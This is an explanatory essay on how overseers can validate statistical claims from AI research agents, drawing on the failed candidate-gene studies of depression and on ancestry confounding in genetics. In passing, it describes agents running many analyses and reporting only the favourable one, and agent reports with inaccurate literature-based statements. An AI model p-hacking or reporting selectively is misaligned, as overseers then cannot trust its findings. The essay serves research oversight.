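# Validating scientific claims produced by AI systems using lessons from statistical genetics

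## Associations, hypotheses and the AI agents that produce them

An AI research agent uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to plan and run analyses and report findings with little human help. Such agents now search medical, genetic and social data for associations, which are statistical links between two measured things and need not be causal. They report these associations faster than people can check them. Human genetics had a similar problem between the 1990s and the 2010s. Researchers published thousands of plausible links between genes and diseases, but most did not appear again in new data. The field then adopted rules that made its findings dependable. Few authors have written about which of those rules suit claims from AI systems, so the comparison rests largely on inference.

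The overseer is whoever must decide whether to accept an agent's claim or act on it, such as a laboratory head, a journal editor or a health agency. Suppose an agent analyzes the DNA and health records of 2,000 people, half of them with depression. It reports that the people with depression more often carry one version of a gene, with a p-value of 0.04. The agent adds that the gene is active in the brain and influences serotonin, the chemical that many antidepressants act on, and it cites forty papers. Nothing in the report looks wrong, but the overseer still has to decide whether to believe it.

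The biological explanation should count for less than it seems to, because most human genes are active in the brain and a system with access to the whole literature can connect nearly any of them to mood. A reader's approval is also weak evidence. In October 2026 researchers at OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research described 1,946 agents that took 32 minutes to interpret the effects of disrupting genes in mouse brains. Experts preferred the agents' joint reports to those of a single agent in 45 of 60 comparisons, but those preferences do not establish that the explanations were accurate, as EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) pointed out. The claim therefore has to be judged mainly on the statistics.

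### The genetics in the example

Any two people share almost all of their DNA sequence. A place in the genome where people differ is called a variant, and each version is called an allele. People inherit one copy of most of their DNA from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given allele. In the example, the 1,000 people with depression have 2,000 copies of the gene, and 660 of these (33%) are the suspect allele. Among the 1,000 people without depression, 600 of the 2,000 copies (30%) are that allele, and the finding is only this difference of three percentage points.

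Allele frequencies also differ between people of different ancestry. A new allele arises in one person and spreads first among that person's descendants. Chance affects which alleles each generation passes on, so allele frequencies drift apart in populations that live separately for a long time, and they drift fastest in small populations. The founders of a new settlement also carry only a sample of the alleles in the population they left. Natural selection adds to these differences where an allele helps people survive, as with the alleles that let adults digest milk. Most of these differences are unrelated to the disease a researcher is studying.

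The gene in the example is invented, but 5-HTTLPR, a variant in the serotonin transporter gene, is a well-known real case. Many studies linked it to depression before much larger ones failed to confirm the link.

### What a p-value of 0.04 leaves open

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic (here, a measure of the gap between the two groups) would have been at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the statistical model were correct. One of these assumptions is the null hypothesis, which here is that the allele and depression have no association. So if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions held, about 4% of samples like this one would show a gap of three points or more in either direction.

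The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.04 therefore does not mean that the finding has a 4% chance of being a fluke, or that the gene has a 96% chance of mattering. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

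To get from the p-value to the question the overseer actually has, one needs two more quantities. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With 1,000 people in each group and the usual cut-off of 0.05 for calling a result significant, a true gap of three points gives a power of about one half. For a true gap of one point, power is only about one in ten, and a study would need nearly 17,000 people in each group to bring it up to 80%. The other quantity is the prior probability, meaning how likely the hypothesis was to be true before anyone ran the study. The two combine as follows:

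share of significant results that are true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + 0.05 × (1 − prior))

Say an agent tests 1,000 variants, of which ten really do affect depression, and has a power of 80% for each. It will find about eight of the ten. It will also flag about 50 of the other 990, because 5% of true null hypotheses cross the line by chance. Of some 58 significant findings, eight are real, or about 14%. Here is the same sum for other values:

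| Prior probability | Share true at 80% power | Share true at 10% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The significance threshold is the same in every cell. Low power makes studies miss real effects, and the right-hand column shows that it also makes their positive findings less believable. Nobody knows the prior probability for a given gene and a given disease, but the genome holds millions of variants, and the prior probability that any one of them has an effect large enough for a study of 2,000 people to detect must be very low. An explanation that the agent wrote after seeing the result does little to raise that probability, because the agent could have written one for whichever gene had come up.

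All this assumes that the overseer knows how many tests the agent ran to produce the report. If the agent ran 20 independent tests of false hypotheses at the 5% significance level, it had a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. With 100 tests, the chance is above 99%. Statisticians have good corrections for this problem, called multiple testing, but they require knowing the number of tests.

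Counting tests gets harder when they are different ways of analysing one hypothesis. The agent could define depression by a questionnaire, a diagnosis or a prescription. It could look at everyone, at women only or at people under 40. It could count copies of the allele or record only whether a person has any, and it could adjust for three different sets of background factors. That makes 54 analyses of a single gene. Because they overlap, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be for 54 independent tests, but it is still well above 5%. Trying many such analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result is called specification search, or p-hacking. Greenland and colleagues state that a p-value assumes, among other things, that intermediate results played no part in deciding which analyses to present. Agents make this search easy, and *The Agentic Garden of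 Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents with different assigned personas that reached opposing conclusions from the same data.

The association could also come from confounding, where a third factor drives both variables. Suppose the 2,000 people come from two ancestry groups. The allele has a frequency of 20% in one and 40% in the other, and has no effect on depression in either. Suppose doctors also diagnose depression more often in the second group, perhaps because its members are poorer or live nearer to clinics, so that this group supplies 65% of the participants with depression and 50% of those without. The allele frequency is then 33% in participants with depression and 30% in those without, which matches the agent's finding. Geneticists call this kind of confounding population stratification. A bigger sample makes the problem worse, because with 20,000 people and the same mixture,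 the gap stays at three points while the p-value drops far below one in a million.

### Running it again, or running it on new people

An overseer who doubts the result will want someone to reproduce or replicate it. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, which here means running the agent's files again. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question, each of which has collected its own data. To replicate the agent's result, researchers would recruit other people with and without depression and count their alleles.

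Reproduction is the easier check, but it can still be difficult. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A successful reproduction is also only weak evidence that a result is correct because, as the National Academies note, an undetected error in the code will give the same wrong answer again. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) describe such an error in *OpenScientist*, their paper on an open-source agent for biomedical data. In early runs, the system read empty cells as zeros and so classed people with no brain-scan result as free of amyloid, the protein deposit that marks Alzheimer's disease.

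Replication can expose a finding produced by chance or by a specification search, because neither can influence data collected after the agent made its choices. It is less effective against confounding, because a false association will replicate if the new sample has the same mixture of ancestries and the same unequal diagnosis. The National Academies do not treat a single replication as conclusive, whether it succeeds or fails. They also advise against requiring both studies to reach significance, and recommend comparing the size and uncertainty of the two results. In the replication projects they examined, across several sciences, success rates ranged from fewer than one study in five to more than three in four. They list the prior plausibility of the hypothesis among the factors that affect replicability.

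### What research agents do

Companies and journalists often call these systems "AI scientists". Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes systems that review literature, form hypotheses, run experiments and analyse data with differing degrees of autonomy.

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, is a fairly typical example of the more autonomous agents. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Kosmos*. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and the system then works in cycles. In each cycle it runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses, writes summaries of them into a shared store, and uses the store to propose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves on average 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. It produces three or four reports that link each statement to a notebook of code or a publication.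 Expert evaluators checked 102 statements from three reports. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements that came from data analysis, but judged only 57.9% of those that combined analysis with literature to be accurate. The overseer in the depression example finds this second kind of statement very convincing.

Google's Co-Scientist concentrates on hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents that generate ideas from the literature, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and revise the better ones. A scientist can add ideas or comments along the way.

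AI systems differ in how much they involve scientists. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, observe that with a general coding assistant the scientist has to ask every question in turn, whereas an end-to-end system such as Kosmos involves the scientist only at the start and the finish. Their own system pauses between rounds so that a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis. Staff at a Taiwanese hospital went further, approving an agent's plans before it ran a genome-wide study of high blood pressure in 286,422 people. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *NVAITC AI Scientist*, report that the agent had defined cases by blood-pressure readings, while the hospital's geneticists used diagnosis codes and prescriptions. Either definition might have looked reasonable in a finished paper, but the team compared the two and had the analysis redone.

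This kind of human involvement is easy to overrate. Ding and colleagues point out that if the record holds only an "accept" or "reject", nobody can later tell whether the review was careful or perfunctory.

### Proofs, laboratory predictions and observational associations

How much an overseer should worry depends largely on what kind of claim the agent has made. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks on an eight-rung ladder by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for a system to pass when it is wrong. Proof-checking software is at the top, and a model's opinion of its own work is at the bottom.

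A mathematical proof written in a formal language is relatively easy to validate. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every logical step and either accepts or rejects the proof, however fluent the prose around it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. The number of earlier failed attempts matters enormously when interpreting a p-value, but it hardly matters for a proof, because those failures don't make a valid proof less valid.

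A prediction about a laboratory result takes longer to check, but an experiment can still contradict it. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, and researchers tested them on cancer cells. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that proposes experiments on brewer's yeast and evaluates the outcomes itself. The experimenter controls what changes, which removes much of the room for confounding. The experiment tests whether the predicted result occurs, but the agent's explanation for that result can still be wrong. Cost also limits testing. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test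 is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

An association in observational data is the hardest of the three to check. Researchers cannot assign alleles at random and see who becomes depressed, so the claim rests on records of people who also differ in many other ways. Easy checks, such as confirming that the code runs, that the cited papers exist and that a second model finds the argument sound, are weak. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that correctly classifies every study it retrieves as supporting or contradictory but still reaches a conclusion that a confounder would overturn. Agents readily make claims based on associations. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test of agents on an artificial biobank (a store of health and biological data), some agents nominated drug targets by screening for correlations.

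The gene associations of the 1990s and 2000s were claims of this third kind, which is the main reason to take the genetic record seriously here. Then as now, datasets offered far more possible associations than real effects large enough to detect, researchers could find a biological rationale for almost any association, and the decisive check required new participants and a lot of money.

AI agents' findings are harder to check than geneticists' findings in one respect and easier in another. A geneticist who tests every measured variant knows how many tests were run, but an agent can keep inventing new variables, subgroups and outcomes, so the number of hypotheses it might have tested has no obvious limit. Geneticists in the 1990s seldom left any trace of the analyses they discarded, whereas software can log every analysis an agent runs. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist interviewed by Undark,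 wants journals and conferences to audit those logs and the code before they accept an agent's findings.

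## Candidate-gene studies and why most did not replicate, 1990s to 2019

In the 1990s geneticists had no affordable way to search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease. Reading even one variant in a few hundred people took time and money, so they had to choose in advance where to look, and most relied on known biology. A candidate-gene study tests one or a few genes that already have a plausible connection with the disease. The approach also seemed to make statistical sense, because a gene with a known role in the disease should have a higher prior probability of association than one picked at random, and a team that tests a single gene does not have to correct for testing thousands of others.

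Serotonin was the obvious starting point for candidate-gene studies of depression. According to the biogenic amine hypothesis, described by Kamran, Bibi and colleagues (2022) in *Major Depressive Disorder*, a shortage of serotonin and related chemicals causes depression by weakening signalling between brain cells. Many antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes serotonin after a cell has released it. 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of repeated DNA next to the gene for this protein, has a short and a long allele. The short allele makes the gene less active, so cells produce less of the transporter. Both alleles are common, and they differ enough in length for the equipment of the time to tell them apart. In 1996 researchers reported that people with the short allele scored higher on neuroticism, a personality trait that often goes with depression.

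### The New Zealand finding and its replications

Studies that compared people with and without depression gave inconsistent results for 5-HTTLPR. In *Influence of Life Stress on Depression*, Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003) proposed that the short allele matters only in people who have been under stress, which geneticists call a gene-environment interaction. The team studied 847 New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since childhood, and counted the stressful events, such as job loss or illness, that each had lived through between the ages of 21 and 26. Among those with four or more events, 33% of people with a short allele had recently been depressed, against 17% of people with two long alleles. This comparison included only about 130 people, roughly one in seven participants. The team found a similar pattern for childhood maltreatment.

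The proposal also explained why earlier studies had disagreed. Heimer's news report on the paper, *Cooking with Nature And Nurture*, quoted its argument that where exposure to risk differs between samples, "candidate genes may fail replication". The argument is true in principle, but it weakened replication as a test, since anyone could now blame a failure on the wrong kind or amount of stress in the new sample.

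This paper and an earlier one from the same group had more than 7,000 citations between them at a time when Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA had about 9,500, according to The Hastings Center's *A Decade’s Worth of Gene-Environment Interaction Studies, in Hindsight*. Dozens of teams tested the interaction, and others pooled their results in meta-analyses. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* (Åslund and Nilsson, 2018) reviews most of the pooled results below. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of depression between groups, and a value of 1 means no difference.

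| Year | Evidence pooled | Interaction with stress |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5 studies | Not found |
| 2009 | 14 studies | Not found |
| 2011 | 54 studies | Found |
| 2014 | 81 studies | Found (p = 0.0000009) |
| 2018 | Studies covering 51,449 people | Found, but small (odds ratio 1.18) |
| 2018 | Original data on 38,802 people, analysed to a plan fixed in advance | Not found |

Karg and colleagues, who produced the 2011 result, also applied their method to the studies in each of the two earlier pools and no longer found the interaction. The disagreement therefore came from the choice of studies.

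The 2018 collaboration, in the last row of the table, deserves the most weight because the participating teams reanalyzed their original data under a plan they had registered beforehand. A meta-analysis of published results inherits any bias in which results were published, so a tiny p-value such as the one from 2014 can reflect that bias as easily as a real effect. The 2018 teams concluded that any interaction must be "of modest effect size and only observable in limited situations".

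### Eighteen genes and 621,214 people

In a 2019 study, Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues searched the literature for genes that at least ten papers had examined for a link with depression between 1991 and 2016, and found 18 to test. More than a third of the studies they identified concerned 5-HTTLPR. They then registered an analysis plan and applied it to 177,950 people in the UK Biobank and to results on another 443,264 people from an international consortium. Individual analyses covered between 62,138 and 443,264 people.

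The team designed its analysis to make effects of the candidate genes easier to detect. It used eight measures of depression, from a lifetime diagnosis to current symptoms, and five measures of adversity, including childhood abuse and poverty. It corrected the significance threshold only for the number of variants, although it had analysed each variant in dozens of ways. For 5-HTTLPR, the smallest p-value for a direct effect was 0.138. The smallest of its 32 interaction p-values was 0.041. If no interaction existed, 32 independent tests would still produce a p-value that small about three times in four.

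Of the 16 variants the team tested individually, only one, in the gene COMT, had a direct effect that passed the threshold. It changed symptom scores by less than 2% per copy, and a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect an effect that small reliably. No interaction passed the threshold. When the team combined all the common variants within each gene, DRD2 showed an association in the consortium data but not in the UK Biobank. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), Keller said that the candidates as a set were "no more related to depression than any random gene out there".

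The study's one notable weakness was that the UK Biobank had not measured 5-HTTLPR directly, so the team inferred each person's alleles from neighbouring variants. When they checked this method on other data, it was correct about 92% of the time or better. Errors at that rate would make a large effect look slightly smaller, but they could not hide it in a sample of this size.

### How common the failures were

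Candidate-gene findings for diseases other than depression also mostly failed to replicate consistently. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) covered more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Of the 166 that had been studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently, meaning in at least three quarters of the studies. One of the six was the exceptionally strong link between the gene APOE and Alzheimer's disease.

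Lohmueller, Pearce and colleagues (2003) got a more encouraging result with a different design. In a meta-analysis of 301 studies of 25 associations, they excluded the first positive report of each association and pooled the follow-ups. Eight of the 25 held up, with modest effects, but the other 17 lacked clear support even with pooling. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A real but modest effect will fail to reach significance in most small studies, so counting successes and failures makes it look false, while pooling can detect it.

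Duncan and Keller (2011) reviewed studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment in psychiatry. As Medical Xpress (2011) reported, they sorted 103 studies published between 2000 and 2009 into first reports of an interaction and attempts to replicate one. Results were significant in 96% of the first reports but only 27% of the replication attempts. The replications that found nothing also had larger samples than the ones that succeeded, whereas larger studies should detect a real effect more often. Duncan and Keller attributed the pattern to publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones.

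In *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, Hewitt (2011), an editor of the journal *Behavior Genetics*, told contributors that the candidate-gene literature was full of reports that "have not stood up to rigorous replication".

### The false positive report probability

Wacholder, Chanock and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Probability That a Positive Report is False*, gave geneticists a way to anticipate these failures. Their false positive report probability is the chance that a statistically significant finding is false. It equals one minus the share of significant findings that are true, which was calculated earlier for the hypothetical depression gene.

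Write π for the prior probability and α for the significance threshold. Of all the hypotheses tested, a share of power × π are true and detected, and a share of α(1 − π) are false but significant by chance. Dividing the false findings by all the findings gives:

false positive report probability = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

A typical candidate-gene study has an α of 0.05, power of 0.2 and a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that its hypothesis is true. Out of a million such hypotheses, 1,000 are true, and the studies detect 200 of them. Of the 999,000 false hypotheses, 49,950 also produce significant results, so about 99.6% of significant findings are false.

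A large genome-wide study might have power of 0.8 and use the far stricter threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, which allows for about a million independent tests. The prior probability is only, say, 1 in 100,000, because nobody has chosen the variants for their biology. Out of a billion hypotheses, 10,000 are true, and the studies find 8,000 of them. Only about 50 false hypotheses pass the threshold, so the false positive report probability is about 0.6%. The findings are far more trustworthy than in the candidate-gene case, despite a prior a hundred times lower, because the ratio of α to power is four million times smaller.

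The formula depends on a prior that nobody can measure, so researchers can choose an optimistic one. In *Highs and lows*, Sicorello, Dieckmann and colleagues (2020) tested 5-HTTLPR in 326 people and put the chance that a positive result would be true at 92%, assuming a prior of 50%. With their reported power of 62% and a prior of 1%, the chance would have been about 11%.

### How the errors reinforced one another

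Candidate-gene researchers expected larger effects than seem to exist. In the largest genome-wide study of depression available to Border's team, the strongest single variant had an odds ratio of 1.044, which corresponds to a difference of roughly one percentage point in allele frequency between people with and without depression. Detecting it with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold takes about 34,000 people. The median sample in Duncan and Keller's survey was 345. A study of that size, split evenly between the two groups, would detect such an effect about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% rate at which it would report an effect that did not exist. Interactions are usually even harder to detect.

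Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019), a widely read commentary on Border's paper, concluded that findings about specific depression genes from fewer than 34,000 people are almost certainly false. This is a little too strong as a general rule, because detecting a variant with a larger effect would take fewer people. But genome-wide studies have searched for common variants with larger effects on depression and found none. And at 6% power, even if the hypotheses tested had a prior probability of one half, 45% of positive results would be false.

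Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 345 people, a study of a common variant reaches significance only if the observed odds ratio is roughly 1.35 or more. If the true odds ratio is 1.044, any significant result would greatly overstate it, an example of the winner's curse. The next team would then base its sample size on the inflated estimate and recruit too few people. Pooled estimates of the direct effect of 5-HTTLPR are consistent with this inflation. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists one meta-analysis with 275 cases and an odds ratio of 1.20, and another with 6,836 cases and an odds ratio of 1.09.

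A low rate of true findings does not explain why so many studies were positive. If none of the hypotheses were true and each team ran a single analysis, 5% of studies would be significant. For 96% of published first reports to be significant, teams would have had to leave about 19 null results unpublished for every significant result they published. Some null results surely went unpublished, but flexible analysis makes the number needed far smaller, because a team that can choose among many analyses seldom ends up with nothing to report.

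Researchers could test the 5-HTTLPR interaction in many ways. In 2010 Caspi, Moffitt and colleagues tabulated more than forty tests, and the results they counted as support included some that appeared only in women or only for sexual abuse. In some studies one short allele was enough to raise the risk, in others it took two, and in others each copy raised it a little. One supporting study had 23 participants, all recovering from hip fractures. Neither of the two studies with more than 4,000 people supported the hypothesis.

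Any one of these patterns could be real, but a hypothesis that fits all of them is very hard to contradict. Åslund and Nilsson tested interactions among up to four factors (the variant, good family relations, family adversity and sex) in one sample of 1,457 adolescents and another of 191. Sicorello and colleagues predicted that people with the short allele would react more strongly to daily events. They found instead that people with two long alleles did (p = 0.036), and still concluded that 5-HTTLPR met all the criteria for a gene that governs sensitivity to the environment.

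*I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* showed this flexibility by combining different measures of the gene, the environment and the outcome for 5-HTTLPR and reporting every result. Only 7.9% of the interactions were significant, little more than the 5% expected by chance. By contrast, *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment* reviewed 315 papers on gene-environment interactions from 2002 to 2015 and found that between 67% and 83% reported a significant interaction, whatever the type of environment. The rate also did not seem to depend on which of the 34 genes was studied, which is odd if only some of them mattered. About 70% of the papers used samples that also appeared in other papers, so many apparent confirmations were not independent.

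Uncontrolled differences in ancestry may have added further false associations, though they would not by themselves produce the gap between first reports and replications.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of the 5-HTTLPR finding had serious arguments, the most important being that the interaction was real but the large studies had measured stress too crudely to detect it. Caspi, Moffitt and colleagues observed in 2010 that almost all the failed replications had relied on brief questionnaires about stress, while studies that used interviews or objective records tended to succeed. People forget events, and people who are depressed recall more bad ones. Large studies often use questionnaires because interviews cost too much, so a meta-analysis that gives large samples more weight may be favoring bad data.

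The pattern was real, but publication bias and chance could also explain it, because the studies with careful interviews were mostly small and small studies are the most vulnerable to both. A planned replication with a large sample helps to separate the two explanations. In *Depression, Stressful Life Events, and the Impact of Variation*, Haberstick, Boardman and colleagues (2016) fixed their main analysis in advance and modelled their measure of stress on the original one. They found the interaction in 4,724 young Americans with a p-value of 0.02, which is some support. But they did not find it when they replaced the diagnosis with a symptom score, or when they tested childhood maltreatment or suicidal thoughts. When they split the sample by sex, the interaction came close to their corrected threshold only in men. A Brazilian team reported in 2015 that it had reproduced the maltreatment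 interaction, so even the better replications supported different parts of the original finding.

Border's team tested whether measurement error could explain their result by simulating data in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma. Even then, their sample would almost always have detected the smallest effect that a study of 1,000 people has an even chance of finding. In the real data, childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66, while its interaction with 5-HTTLPR had an odds ratio of 0.988, which is almost no effect. It is hard to see how a questionnaire could measure trauma well enough to show the first result but too badly to show any trace of a large interaction. The team could still have missed a very small interaction, or one confined to unusual circumstances, but neither would be the effect that Caspi and colleagues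 reported in 2003.

A second defence was that depression was too vague a trait, and that a gene's effect would be clearer on something closer to the biology, such as how strongly the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, responds to frightening faces. Several imaging studies found stronger responses in people with the short allele. Flint and Munafò (2013), in *Candidate and non-candidate genes in behavior genetics*, replied that the effects of variants on brain size are about as small as the effects of variants on other traits, and that the imaging literature contains many false positives. Imaging studies tend to be small because brain scans are expensive.

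Others argued that critics had misunderstood what the gene does. According to *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, a letter answering Duncan and Keller, supposed risk alleles often work as "plasticity alleles", which make people more responsive to good environments as well as bad ones. If so, studies that measured only stress would miss the response to good environments, and their results would vary with how much support the participants had. The hypothesis is coherent, and nothing in the genetics rules it out. But it was proposed after the failures it was meant to explain, and testing it requires larger samples than testing the original idea because it adds another variable.

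### Why a good mechanism gave so little protection

Caspi, Moffitt and colleagues also argued that the usual concern about false positives did not apply to 5-HTTLPR, because consistent evidence from brain imaging, monkeys and genetically altered mice put its prior probability far from zero. But with α at 0.05 and power at 0.2, the prior has to reach 1 in 5 before a significant finding is as likely to be true as false. If biological knowledge raises a gene's prior tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the false positive report probability falls only from 99.6% to about 96%.

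The animal studies also tested a slightly different hypothesis. Mice that lack the serotonin transporter entirely are more anxious than other mice, which is good evidence that the transporter affects anxiety in mice. This does not show that a common variant that only lowers the gene's activity has a noticeable effect on depression in people. Thousands of genes are necessary for a healthy brain, and common variants in most of them change very little.

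The mechanism could also have supported the opposite prediction. The short allele reduces the amount of transporter, and many antidepressants block the transporter, so one might have expected the allele to protect people from depression. Defenders reply that the allele may act during brain development, long before anyone takes a drug. That may be true, but if biology can explain a result in either direction, its agreement with the observed result is weak evidence.

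Journals had treated biological plausibility as a mark of quality. *Genetics in psychiatry* quotes a *Nature Genetics* editorial, written when failed replications were already troubling the field, that called for large samples, small p-values and associations that "make biological sense". Almost every candidate-gene paper could meet the last requirement because researchers had picked the gene for its biological plausibility, so the requirement could do little to separate true findings from false ones.

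Relaxin-3, a signalling molecule in the brain, was a strong candidate because experiments on rodents had linked it to behaviour resembling depression and anxiety. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (Wong, Arathimos et al., 2023) tested 15 variants in the relevant genes in samples of 85,881 to 386,769 people. Most of the variants were chosen because software predicted that they alter how the genes work. After correction for multiple testing, none was associated with depression, anxiety or metabolic disease. The same analysis did detect the associations with depression that an earlier genome-wide study had found for three other variants. Both studies drew on the UK Biobank, so this was a check on the method and not a replication.

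Researchers still publish candidate-gene studies. *Integrating NRG1 and OXT Polymorphisms, Maternal Psychological Vulnerability, and Obstetric–Neonatal Outcomes*, a pilot study from August 2026, examines two candidate genes in mothers, while acknowledging that most earlier positive reports came from underpowered studies with flexible analyses. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review from June 2026, notes that many of the reported interactions between single genes and exercise are biologically plausible. But it considers a large, repeatable interaction with any one common variant unlikely, because genome-wide studies have found the risk of depression spread over a great many variants, each with a very small effect.

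## Ancestry and other hidden differences as causes of false associations, 1988 to 2022

Larger samples and fixed analysis plans exposed most of the candidate-gene errors, because chance findings tend to disappear with more data. False associations caused by population stratification, the confounding by ancestry in the earlier depression example, persist in larger samples, so geneticists needed other ways to detect and remove them.

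### A link without an effect

Suppose a study pools two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 80% carry an allele and 20% are ill. In group B, 20% carry it and 5% are ill. The allele has no effect, so within each group carriers and non-carriers fall ill at the same rate.

| | Carriers, ill | Carriers, well | Non-carriers, ill | Non-carriers, well | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 640 | 40 | 160 | 1 |
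| Group B | 10 | 190 | 40 | 760 | 1 |
| Pooled | 170 | 830 | 80 | 920 | 2.36 |

The pooled odds ratio is (170/830) / (80/920), or about 2.36. Four in five carriers come from group A, where the illness is four times as common. Therefore, 17% of carriers are ill, compared with 8% of non-carriers, even though the allele does not change anyone's risk.

The p-value for the pooled result is about one in a billion, far below the 5×10⁻⁸ threshold of genome-wide studies. If the proportions stayed the same, changing the number of people would not change the odds ratio, but the p-value would be 0.054 with a tenth as many people and below 10⁻⁸⁰ with ten times as many. A strict threshold does not guard against this kind of result, because chance did not produce it.

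The false association arises only because the two groups differ in both their rate of illness and their share of carriers. If either were the same in both groups, the pooled odds ratio would be 1. Analysing each group separately also solves the problem, but only if the researchers know who belongs to which group. In real populations, people often have mixed ancestry, and many studies never record ancestry at all.

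### Diabetes in Arizona and height in European Americans

In 1988 William Knowler and colleagues described a false association among 4,920 Native Americans in Arizona. About 8% of people with a certain inherited set of antibody markers had diabetes, against 29% of people without it. The markers mostly identified people with some European ancestors, who had a lower risk of diabetes for other reasons. Roughly two thirds of people of European descent carry this set of markers, compared with about 1% of people whose ancestors were all Native American. Knowler's team had recorded how much Native American ancestry each person had, and among people with similar ancestry the difference in diabetes rates nearly disappeared. Without those records, researchers could have taken the difference as evidence that a gene near the markers protects against diabetes.

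Stratification is easier to miss among European Americans, whom medical studies usually treat as a single group. In 2005 a team comparing tall and short European Americans found a strong association (p < 10⁻⁶) between height and a variant in LCT, the gene for the enzyme that digests milk sugar. The variant's frequency ranges from 20% to 80% across Europe, and both the variant and height vary between the northwest and the southeast. When the team rematched the participants by European ancestry, the association shrank greatly.

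The team had already run the standard checks for stratification using 178 other variants and found no sign of it. *Discerning the Ancestry of European Americans in Genetic Association Studies* describes a second attempt on 368 of the same people, using 300 variants chosen to reveal differences within Europe. This panel detected the stratification and corrected for it. A candidate-gene study that measured only a few variants could not realistically have done the same.

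An allele whose frequency varies by region can still have real effects. In data from about 19,000 people of European ancestry, *Unappreciated subcontinental admixture in Europeans and European Americans* confirmed that the LCT variant's links with height and LDL cholesterol were false. Its association with body mass index remained after the same correction for ancestry.

### Using parents as controls

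Family-based tests avoid the problem by comparing alleles within a family. In the transmission disequilibrium test, published in 1993, researchers collect DNA from people with a disease and from their parents. They then pick out the parents who have one copy of the suspect allele and one copy of the alternative. Such a parent passes on either allele with a probability of one half. The researchers count how often these parents passed on the suspect allele (b) and how often they passed on the other one (c), and calculate:

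test statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If 200 such parents passed on the suspect allele 120 times and the alternative 80 times, the statistic is 8 and the p-value about 0.005. Ancestry cannot produce this result, because the control is the allele that the same parent did not pass on. In the worked example, parents in group A would carry the allele more often than parents in group B, but parents with one copy would still pass it on half the time in both groups.

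*Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* describes a family-based method for traits such as height. Researchers estimate the trait's association with the alleles that parents passed on and with those they did not, then subtract the second estimate from the first. Untransmitted alleles can be associated with the child's height through shared ancestry or the home the parents provide, but the child does not carry them. The subtraction therefore leaves the effect of the child's own alleles, as long as the parents' alleles do not change how the child's alleles work.

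These tests are expensive. Parents whose two copies of a genetic marker are identical provide no information for the transmission test, and for diseases of old age, the patients' parents have usually died. Geneticists therefore also wanted corrections that worked on unrelated people.

### Genomic control and principal components

A genome-wide study measures hundreds of thousands of variants, and most have no noticeable effect on the disease. Together they show how much the cases and controls differ in ancestry. Genomic control, introduced in 1999, uses them in three steps:

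1. Calculate the association statistic (a chi-squared value) for every variant.
2. Take the median and divide it by 0.455, which is the median that chance alone would produce. The result is called λ, the inflation factor.
3. Divide every variant's statistic by λ.

If the median is 0.65, for example, λ is 1.43. Dividing by λ lowers a variant's statistic from 20 to 14 and raises its p-value from about 0.000008 to 0.0002.

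This method applies the same correction to every variant, although some variants differ in frequency between populations far more than others. It therefore corrects far too little for a variant like the one in LCT and needlessly corrects variants that have the same frequency everywhere.

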